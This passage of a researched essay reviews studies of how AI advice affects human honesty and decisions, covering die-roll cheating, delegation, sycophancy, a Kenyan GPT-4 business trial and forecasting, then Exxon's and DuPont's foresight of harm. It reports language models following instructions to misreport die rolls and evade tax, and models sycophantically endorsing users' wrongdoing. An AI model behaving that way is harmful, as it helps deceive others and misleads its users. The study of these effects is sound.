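So far the players have received facts, but an assistant can also recommend a course of action. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such advice makes people more or less honest. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning 50 pence for each point they reported, and one in ten actually received the money. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest reports should average 3.5, so Leib and colleagues could estimate from a group's average how much it had lied.

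Before the roll, most of the 1,817 participants read a short piece of advice that urged them either to be honest or to report a high number. Some of the advice came from people whom Leib and colleagues had paid to write it. The rest came from GPT-J, an early language model that they had trained on those people's texts. These are the average reports from participants who didn't know whether a person or a machine had written their advice:

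| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.99 |
| For honesty, from AI | 4.01 |
| For honesty, from a person | 3.93 |
| For dishonesty, from AI | 4.60 |
| For dishonesty, from a person | 4.59 |

Without any advice, people lied about their rolls, overstating them by about half a point on average. Advice to lie more than doubled this to 1.1 points, while advice to be honest had no measurable effect. Knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference, which is a problem for laws that rely on AI systems identifying themselves.

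Leib and colleagues think that bad advice works by giving people an excuse. Participants who had read it rated lying as more appropriate and more common than those who had read the honest advice did. It is easier to explain why the honest advice failed, since everyone already knew that a false report was false and the advice told them nothing new. A tool that tells a manager about contaminated wells may give him new information, and that could work even though moral encouragement didn't.

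Leib and colleagues also recruited advisers who earned exactly what their advisee earned. These advisers earned more if the advisee lied, but they weren't told which behaviour to encourage. People who read their advice, or the AI texts based on it, lied more than people who got no advice, judging by their higher reports, although for one of the AI versions the difference fell just short of statistical significance. These advisers resemble a reasoning-assistance tool built to serve its user's interests.

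GPT-J is much smaller and less capable than current AI systems. A more capable assistant might refuse to recommend lying, or might recommend it more persuasively. The finding about how people respond to such advice will probably remain true for longer, since GPT-J's texts influenced participants as much as human-written ones, and participants couldn't tell the two apart.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

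People can also avoid cheating in person by handing over the whole task. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one, 597 people each saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported. The honest total was 35 cents and the maximum was 60, so reporting the maximum gained a cheater 25 cents.

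Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to instruct a simple program to report them, by writing a rule for each number, by choosing a set of examples for it to imitate, or by setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| Who reported, and how | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program with exact rules | 75% |
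| A program with chosen examples | 50% |
| A program with a goal on a dial | 15% |

More people asked for cheating when they could ask for it less explicitly. To cheat with rules, a participant has to type that a two should become a six, whereas with the dial he only has to express an interest in profit. Köbis and colleagues think the dial spares him the discomfort of seeing himself as a cheat. They got almost the same results in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

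The 15% calls for some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. Some participants may have picked a middle setting without thinking hard about what it meant. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and new labels on the dial made no difference.

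A factory manager who tells a planning tool to minimise the cost of solvents is setting a goal, as if on a dial, without asking the tool to poison anyone. If the cheapest plan poisons the wells, he can tell himself that he never chose that, and he has less reason to ask how the plan works. This is wilful ignorance again, but he doesn't even have to ignore a button that would inform him.

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, and written instructions produced much less cheating than the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating by their own account. They asked no more often when writing for an AI than when writing for a person. Independent readers judged that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, so the participants may have slightly underreported it.

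The larger difference appeared when someone had to carry out the instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave them to 975 people and four language models. When told to report the maximum every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Many of the people refused and reported honestly, even though they earned less by doing so.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating hurt a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross as a tax. The models followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people followed between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. Participants also asked for slightly more evasion when writing for an AI. On average, they intended it to declare 83% of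 their income, compared with 85% when they wrote for a person.

These results are the strongest laboratory support for the fear about selfish users. They also fit Forethought's point about AI replacing reluctant helpers. In the tax task, human helpers would often have refused a person who wanted to cheat, and software refused less often. Even if AI never makes anyone more inclined to cheat, it can make cheating more common by replacing people who would have refused to help.

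Companies that make these models can add warnings against cheating. Köbis and colleagues tried six, and most reduced it. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's instruction. A general reminder about fairness in the model's background instructions did much less, except with GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. A company can't write a separate ban for every way its customers might hurt someone, so the most effective warning is also the least practical. All four models are old by the standards of 2026, and current ones may refuse more, but the other three were harder to restrain than GPT-4, so there is no reason to assume steady improvement.

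*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation can make people less selfish in a game where a group has to contribute enough together to avoid a shared loss. The same article cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in a set of economic games could secretly let a language model decide for them. They did so about 41% of the time, and total payoffs didn't fall.

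The games reward different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the die task, the selfish choice is a lie that costs no other player anything. In the collective game, a selfish group may lose its money, so a person who plans ahead has a selfish reason to contribute. Delegation seems most dangerous when the people harmed are outside the game, as they are with the wells.

### Approval from an assistant

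If a careless person asks an AI system whether he has behaved badly, as Stuhlmüller hoped, he still needs an honest answer. He may not get one because of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to approve of what its user says or does.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong, and other readers had voted that they were. Eleven AI models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing deception, irresponsibility and other harmful acts.

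The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone had left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins, and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said that it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up, and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

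Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and saw either a flattering AI reply or a critical one. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system for eight rounds. They used either a version set up to approve of the user about as often as commercial products do, or a version set up not to.

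People who talked to the flattering version about their own conflicts rated themselves 25% more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who talked to the other version. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 62% and 28%. The smaller figures are the better guide, because people have more settled opinions about their own quarrels. Even these measure what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

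Cheng and colleagues found a possible reason in the conversations. The flattering system mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view. A planning tool that leaves out the neighbours could likewise make the factory manager more confident that he had considered everything.

Cheng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Science* in March 2026, with more data to support these conclusions. They report that AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and a single conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility.

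In the 2025 experiments, users rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more inclined to use it again. Since developers train models partly on users' ratings, these preferences reward them for making sycophantic products. Soraperra's clients had to search for an adviser who would keep quiet about the harm, whereas people who use a sycophantic assistant already have one.

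The same experiments can also be read more hopefully. In the two from 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave everyone a reply from an AI system, either flattering or candid, and people who got the candid reply were more willing to make amends. Because no group went without an assistant, the results can't show how much of this difference comes from flattery making people worse and how much from candour making them better. But a tool's maker can decide which kind of reply to offer, and for careless users this decision may matter more than how clever the tool is.

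### Does more reasoning make anyone more considerate?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperated less in economic games than models that answer directly. The reasoning models also punished uncooperative players less. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

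This evidence concerns how the models themselves play, and they may advise a person to play differently. But it fits the orthogonality thesis, which Vaintrob used to argue against the idea that better decisions lead to better aims. In a game where each player gains by holding back while others contribute, a careful reasoner will work that out. A user who hands over such a decision and asks only for the best result may get a more selfish choice from a better reasoner.

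People can learn to look for side effects, though it is hard to show how much any particular method helps. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education Using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, studied a university course meant to teach future software designers to anticipate harm. Students acted out product decisions with little information, and read philosophy and cases of technology gone wrong. The researchers compared 67 of these students with 315 similar students who hadn't taken the course.

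To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers first had students read about products without any mention of ethics and say what a developer should consider. The students later saw versions that spelled out the ethical problem. Those who had taken the course were more aware of potential harms, and more of them intended to consult people with different perspectives. They also reported giving more priority to society's goals over their own as developers.

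Foster-Hanson and colleagues rightly don't claim that the course caused this, since students who sign up for an ethics course may well have cared more to begin with. Their study measured what students noticed and intended, not what they later built. Still, it suggests what kind of help a reasoning tool would have to give. Designers of harmful features often say that they didn't foresee the consequences, as Aza Raskin has said of infinite scroll, the feature he invented that loads new posts as a user reaches the end of a page. A tool that routinely prompted designers to consider who else a product would affect could have raised the question before anyone built it.

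Foster-Hanson and colleagues also warn that deliberation gives people more opportunity to justify what they already wanted to do, and can make them overconfident. A designer might use the tool to get a list of possible harms, then treat the list as proof that he has been responsible.

### From a few cents to a company's decisions

Most of these experiments offered very small rewards. Dana's players kept an extra dollar, Leib's could gain at most £2.50, by reporting a one as a six, and Köbis's could gain 25 cents. A company deciding about a factory may not behave like these players.

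The die task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory. Leib and colleagues cite studies in which people who lied more in the task were also more likely to travel on public transport without paying and to miss work without a reason. Köbis and colleagues add deceptive selling, and say that the tax task has a good record of matching real tax compliance. Researchers have also found people avoiding unwelcome information outside the laboratory, for example about refugees. These comparisons make it reasonable to apply the results to individuals making minor decisions, such as a salesman who lets an assistant write his pitch.

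Larger stakes could make people behave better or worse. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when being fair costs them less. A manager whose bonus depends on the cheap solvent has much more to lose by looking than a player with a dollar at risk, so he may avoid information more. But the harm is also much larger than a stranger's loss of four dollars, and the law may punish him for it. If inspectors or courts don't accept ignorance as an excuse, not looking protects him less than it protects a player in an experiment. Köbis and colleagues point out that software may also leave more evidence than a conversation with an employee. That could deter some people from asking it to cheat.

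The participants also differed from managers in that they decided alone, about their own money, and usually once. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks left out collusion and other social influences. A manager answers to superiors, competes with other firms and can tell himself that he acts for the shareholders. He may also have colleagues who object, which no player in the die task had.

Companies can also divide knowledge among employees, whereas the player who doesn't click still makes the choice himself. One employee may run the analysis, a second may leave the awkward page out of the summary, and a third may approve the plan without knowing the page existed. If the tool warns only the first employee about the wells, the person who approves the solvent may never see the warning.

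## Kenyan businesses and managers who took advice from a chatbot

Unlike an employee of a large company, the owner of a small shop reads the advice, makes the decision and lives with the profit or loss. Small businesses are therefore a good place to test the first of Stuhlmüller's claims, that a reasoning tool improves its users' decisions by their own standards. If advice from an AI system can't help a struggling shopkeeper earn more, which he is trying to do, we should doubt that it will help careless people notice harm they aren't looking for.

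### An adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. Otis and colleagues recruited them through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI, so the trial didn't attract people especially keen on AI.

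They then chose 322 owners at random and gave them a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that such guides hardly ever change anything, and only one owner in the whole trial later mentioned them, so the second group effectively had no help.

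Otis and colleagues spent months writing the assistant's instructions and testing them with Kenyan business owners. They instructed it to act as a business mentor for people with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to hear more about it. The researchers also warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

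Over the next two months, the researchers asked all the owners four times about their revenue and profits, and combined the answers into one index. On average, the assistant made almost no difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the businesses' results varied), with an uncertainty range of −0.06 to 0.16. Earlier experiments with AI at work had found average gains of up to about 0.40, and this trial was precise enough to rule out a gain that large.

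The average hid a difference between owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial and those whose businesses were doing worse. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare the two groups. According to the final version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, the assistant made the weaker owners' results nearly 10% worse, while the stronger owners may have gained more than 15%.

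The weaker owners' loss is better established than the stronger owners' gain. After a correction for testing several outcomes, the loss was still statistically significant, but the gain fell just short. The difference between the two groups was also significant. Neither an owner's gender nor previous use of ChatGPT made a clear difference, which suggests that the stronger owners' advantage wasn't simply familiarity with chatbots.

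### Similar questions, different choices

Otis and colleagues looked through 4,810 messages and found little sign that the weaker owners used the assistant less or asked worse questions. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and got similar advice, on average about two dozen suggestions each. The researchers also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group.

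The groups did differ in what they changed afterwards. Stronger owners who had the assistant tended to describe changes that suited their particular business. One started renting out gaming accessories in his cyber café, and another found a different source of power for use during blackouts. Weaker owners more often turned to discounts and advertising. The online appendix to the trial gives the share of owners who mentioned either one when describing recent changes (the figures with the assistant are adjusted for how much each owner wrote):

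| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker owners | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger owners | 55% | 50% |

Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker owners picked generic advice that didn't fit their situation, and lost money because lower prices and more advertising didn't bring in enough new customers. This is plausible, but among owners without the assistant, the stronger ones mentioned discounts and advertising more often than the weaker ones did, so these can't be bad ideas in themselves. The weaker owners may have cut prices at the wrong time or by too much, or may not have had enough savings to wait for new customers. We can't determine which from counting words in their answers.

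The explanation for the split between stronger and weaker owners has also changed since the trial. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but their later analysis of the messages didn't support this. Both explanations came from looking through the data after the trial, so accounts of shopkeepers being too quick to offer discounts deserve less trust than the split, which came from a planned comparison between randomly chosen groups.

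Two conversations in the appendix suggest what better judgement might involve. A milk seller, one of the weaker owners, asked what else he could sell, and the assistant suggested other dairy products, such as cheese and yoghurt. He tried this, then reported that he couldn't find a reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. When he asked again, adding that yoghurt hadn't worked, the first suggestion on the assistant's new list was to make cheese.

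One of the stronger owners ran a fast-food stall next to a minibus terminus. The assistant suggested offering unusual dishes, starting a loyalty programme and getting involved in community events. The owner objected that new dishes would raise prices for low- and middle-income customers, and that community events could be expensive. The assistant then suggested cheaper versions, such as using local ingredients and paper punch cards. Both owners first got a generic list, but this one pointed out its problems before spending any money.

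In both conversations, GPT-4 immediately offered five suggestions, although its instructions told it to find out about the business first, so the assistant may be partly at fault. Before proposing cheese, a better assistant might have asked the milk seller why people hadn't bought the yoghurt.

A weak business owner is not the same as a less careful actor in the sense used so far. Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profits, but nobody measured how the owners' decisions affected other people. A price cut that loses the owner money may even be good for his customers. The trial shows that people can have plenty of advice, act on it and end up further from their own goals. This casts doubt on the hope that a reasoning tool would improve careless users' decisions, because a person who chooses badly among ways to make money may also choose badly among ways to avoid harm.

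### Narrow tasks and newer trials

Before this trial, most research suggested that AI would help weaker workers catch up. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a study of customer-support staff whose productivity rose by 15% when an AI system helped them answer customers. The least experienced gained the most, up to 30%. But the same review describes a telemarketing company where a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. This left the staff with the difficult ones, which slowed down the less skilled salespeople but not the more skilled.

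The results from online shops fall in between. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), smaller and newer sellers often appeared to gain more from AI than established ones did, but most of the differences were too uncertain to count as evidence.

In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review, April 2026), Otis and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings. A beginner can use what the software writes with few changes when the task is narrow, such as replying to a customer's complaint. Running a business also requires deciding which problem to work on and which of many reasonable-sounding ideas to try, so the software's ideas are more useful to people who are already better at making those decisions.

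Deciding whether a plan will hurt anyone is more like running a business than answering a complaint. A factory manager who asks about solvents may get a dozen considerations and must work out which apply to his site. Otis and colleagues suggest giving the AI system more information about the business, such as its accounts, so that it can exclude unsuitable advice itself. They also propose checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. A designer could add similar warnings about harm to neighbours.

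GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well offer fewer generic suggestions. The closest successor to the Kenyan trial is still running. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) registers a trial with 332 business owners in and around Kampala, half of whom have access to an AI mentor from November 2025 to November 2026. The trial will measure sales and profits, so it should show whether the weaker owners' losses were peculiar to an early model.

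Two other recent experiments suggest that users can learn to get more out of AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers showed some of 515 fast-growing startups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and those startups found 44% more uses for it than the others. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who had practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on a business plan, against 60.5% for students who hadn't. That experiment had only 52 students, the result was barely significant, and a good mark for a plan doesn't guarantee a profit. Still, software that exercises people's judgement might suit weaker users better than software that gives them a list.

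### Forecasts of Nvidia's share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. The participants saw the recent share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, and forecast the price a month later. Half of them could then question ChatGPT, while the other half discussed Nvidia with one another. Afterwards everyone made a new forecast.

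| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Higher | Lower |
| Confidence | Higher, to the point of overconfidence | More cautious |
| Accuracy | Worse than before | Better than before |

Parra-Moyano and colleagues think that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made the managers very confident. The managers who talked to each other faced sceptical colleagues, which made them more careful.

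The accuracy result calls for some caution because all the forecasts were about one company. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the researchers chose Nvidia because its share price had risen so much. With only one share, how accurate the most optimistic group looks depends on whether the price keeps soaring. A test with fifty companies would depend much less on luck. The confidence finding doesn't have this weakness, since the managers became more confident before anyone knew what the price would do.

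The experiment compares ChatGPT with a conversation with other managers, rather than with a manager thinking alone. Such conversations are a good source of advice, and most companies can already have them. A manager who asks a chatbot instead of raising the matter at a meeting doesn't hear from the colleague who would have said that the price couldn't keep rising forever. In the solvent example, he might not hear from the colleague who lives near the factory.

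### A good forecasting assistant and a bad one

The results of a larger experiment favoured AI advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, and the number of commercial flights on one day. Each person could consult one of three kinds of AI assistant.

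The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from how often similar things had happened before, break hard questions into easier ones and say how uncertain it was. The bad assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The third assistant was an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts, and its users served as the comparison group.

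Schoenegger and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the truth and put the six questions on a common scale. Lower numbers are better:

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced people's errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. This is odd, because when the researchers asked the assistants directly how many migrants would arrive, the bad one's answer was nearly six times too high, while the good one's was about 20% too high.

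Much of the oddity comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations that the computers behind the currency make each second. The hash rate is enormous, and Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused it with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The bad assistant's users tended to give far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so they rightly ask for a further test.

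Even then, people with the bad assistant did better than people whose assistant made no forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues think that discussing numbers with a capable model made people deliberate more. Another, simpler reason may be that few people have any idea how many commercial flights there are in a day, so even a poor estimate can keep them from being wrong by a factor of ten.

This could also explain why the Nvidia managers got worse. Schoenegger's participants forecast the stock index more accurately with either version of GPT-4 Turbo, so AI advice can help people forecast share prices. But the managers had just seen a chart of recent prices and already knew roughly what number to give. They had little to gain from a chatbot's estimate, and its confident tone could still mislead them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different comparison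 groups. Schoenegger and colleagues had no group that worked entirely alone, and they admit that their data can't rule out that people do worse with an AI assistant than with none, though they think this unlikely.

They also expected less skilled forecasters to gain more, but found no difference in gains by skill level. They measured skill crudely, with a few short questions. Still, the result fits the distinction between narrow and open-ended tasks. A forecaster gets one number to accept or adjust, whereas the Kenyan owners had to choose among two dozen suggestions and then carry them out.

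These forecasts date from November 2023, when AI forecasting was already improving quickly. Schoenegger and colleagues recall that GPT-4 by itself did not significantly outperform random guessing in an earlier tournament. By the time they wrote, other researchers had brought AI systems close to the accuracy of human crowds by letting them look up information or by combining several models. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so we can't infer from the 2023 results how accurately they forecast in late 2026.

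Schoenegger and colleagues also warn that the human contribution to forecasting may not last. They compare it to chess, where people were much stronger than computers until about 1994, could still improve on a computer's play for the next ten years, and after that had little to add. If forecasting goes the same way, a user will do best to accept the number he gets. He will still have to decide what to ask for and what to do about the answer, and the Kenyan owners made the second decision badly. Users of Forethought's proposed forecasting tools would face the same difficulty, however accurate the tools became.

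### What users need to bring

Of these requirements, judgement has the most evidence behind it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a reasoning tool will make up for poor judgement. In the conversations above, the assistant warned against a bad idea only after the fast-food owner had raised the objections, and careless users, more or less by definition, don't stop to raise objections.

A user also needs to ask a good question. Otis and colleagues told owners not to write just "How can I make more money?" and gave them a better, 31-word example, in which a sugarcane farmer mentions his county, his two acres and the drought hurting his crops. The questions owners sent averaged about 14 words in both groups. The quality of the questions therefore doesn't explain why the groups diverged, but it may help explain why the average owner gained so little, since an assistant that knows almost nothing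 about a business can hardly give advice that fits it.

The same is true of harm to others. The milk seller knew that his customers disliked the yoghurt and could tell the chatbot. People downstream of a factory don't usually tell the manager how it affects them, so he may have no harm to describe even if he is willing to write a long question.

Finally, users need someone or something to point out their mistakes, and they have to be willing to listen. The managers who talked to their peers heard criticism whether they wanted it or not, but chatbot users have to ask for it, and may have to ask more than once because these systems so readily approve of what their users do. A company could require its staff to ask the AI system for the strongest case against a plan, or to show its answer to a colleague before acting on it. Both take little effort, but organisations that make a habit of them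 are already fairly careful.

This makes the fear about selfish users more serious. In Vaintrob's simplest case, a tool improves everyone's decisions by the same proportion. If the Kenyan pattern holds more widely, a tool improves the decisions of capable organisations and may worsen those of weak ones. A large company has analysts who can write a detailed question, managers who can reject generic suggestions and lawyers whose job is to raise objections, but it may not care about the people who live next to its factories.

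## Organisations that foresaw the harm: Exxon, DuPont and the British government

Exxon, DuPont and the British government each foresaw harm without the help of AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast how much fossil fuels would warm the planet, and scientists at the chemical company DuPont worked out what one of its best-known products would do to the ozone layer. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe pandemic. Because each organisation already had the kind of foresight that a reasoning tool should supply, these cases let us test on its own one of the claims behind Stuhlmüller's hope, that seeing the harm changes what people do.

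These cases are famous partly because something went wrong. When an organisation foresees harm and quietly drops its plan, historians have little to write about, so the famous cases can't show how often foresight prevents harm. They are better evidence of what helps or hinders foresight.

### Exxon's forecasts of global warming

In 2015 journalists uncovered internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the accuracy of the company's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside researchers.

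Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures from the year it appeared until 2019, or until the projection ended. They counted it as accurate if the gap between projected and measured warming per decade was small enough to be statistical noise. Ten of the 16 met this standard. But forecasters who understand the climate perfectly can still be wrong about warming if they misjudge how much carbon dioxide people will emit. To allow for this, the researchers also compared projected and measured warming relative to the amount of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. On this measure, 12 of the 16 were accurate.

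A projection with wide margins of error passes such tests easily, so each one also got a skill score. Roughly,

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores 0%. On average, Exxon's projections did about as well as those of academic and government scientists:

| | Exxon | Academic and government scientists |
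|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16 | 18 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill, warming for a given amount of trapped heat | 67% | 69% |

Two of the 18 projections in the last column are also among Exxon's, but leaving them out hardly changes the comparison. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming, and on the second measure it did worse than assuming no warming at all.

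A 1982 projection matters most here because it reached the people who ran the company. Exxon's scientists appear to have made it as part of a forecasting exercise for the corporate planning department, and it went into a confidential briefing that circulated widely among managers. Its skill score was 82%, although it narrowly failed the test of accuracy over time. A reasoning tool probably could not have given Exxon's planners a much better forecast in 1982.

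Exxon's public statements differed from its internal projections. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999 Lee Raymond, chief executive of the newly merged ExxonMobil, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

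The company's scientists had also estimated when people would be able to tell man-made warming from natural variation. The median date in eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. In 2004, ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to judge the human role.

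ExxonMobil says that people who accuse it of having known are wrong. Some evidence supports it. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, so the company was not hiding its research from other scientists, and governments could have learned much the same from their own scientists. Supran and Oreskes are also not neutral. They disclose that both have given expert input to lawsuits over climate deception and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. But anyone can repeat their comparison of old graphs with temperature records, and none of these objections explains why two chief executives dismissed a kind of modelling that their own scientists had done well.

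Unlike the players in the wilful-ignorance experiments, Exxon paid to find out about the harm, but it then told everyone else that the harm was impossible to know. A better forecast would not have changed what it said, because the company already had a good one.

Exxon had a partial excuse for continuing to sell oil. If it had sold less, its competitors might have sold more, so it could have lost a lot of money and done little for the climate. Governments could have solved this problem by limiting every company at once, but ExxonMobil cast doubt on the science, which made it harder for them to win public support for such limits.

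### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont also spent years stressing scientific uncertainty, but it later changed its mind. It sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the name Freon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and harm people, animals and plants.

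DuPont then owned over half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company helped pay for research into the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it asked Congress to wait two or three years, and warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman in July 1975 calling the theory "a science fiction tale", about two weeks after the company had made its promise in a newspaper advertisement.

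DuPont's customers were the first to act on CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its sprays, and other companies followed. The American government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European governments rejected this approach, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. As a result, DuPont strongly opposed rules that applied only in the United States.

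In the early 1980s the danger seemed to recede. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration also had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. The substitutes it had found were too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were available.

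British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. No model had predicted it, and researchers disagreed about the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario they tried led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further, and in September DuPont publicly supported an international limit. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000.

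DuPont still opposed going much further. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, told American senators in a letter of 4 March 1988 that the company stood by its promise of 1975, according to Greenpeace, which campaigned against DuPont. At the time, the company maintained that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days after the letter, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% there in winter. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed recommended cutting production, and within a week senior managers agreed to end it.

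The announcement gave no end date. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that DuPont hoped to have substitutes for use in refrigeration within five years. It also reported that the company's own analysis showed the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal Protocol.

DuPont credited science for its decision, and one official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing supports DuPont's explanation, and the company had adjusted its position when the evidence changed earlier in the decade. But Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, so the panel only hastened the decision. In 1986 nobody had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and until then DuPont had treated such uncertainty as a reason to wait.

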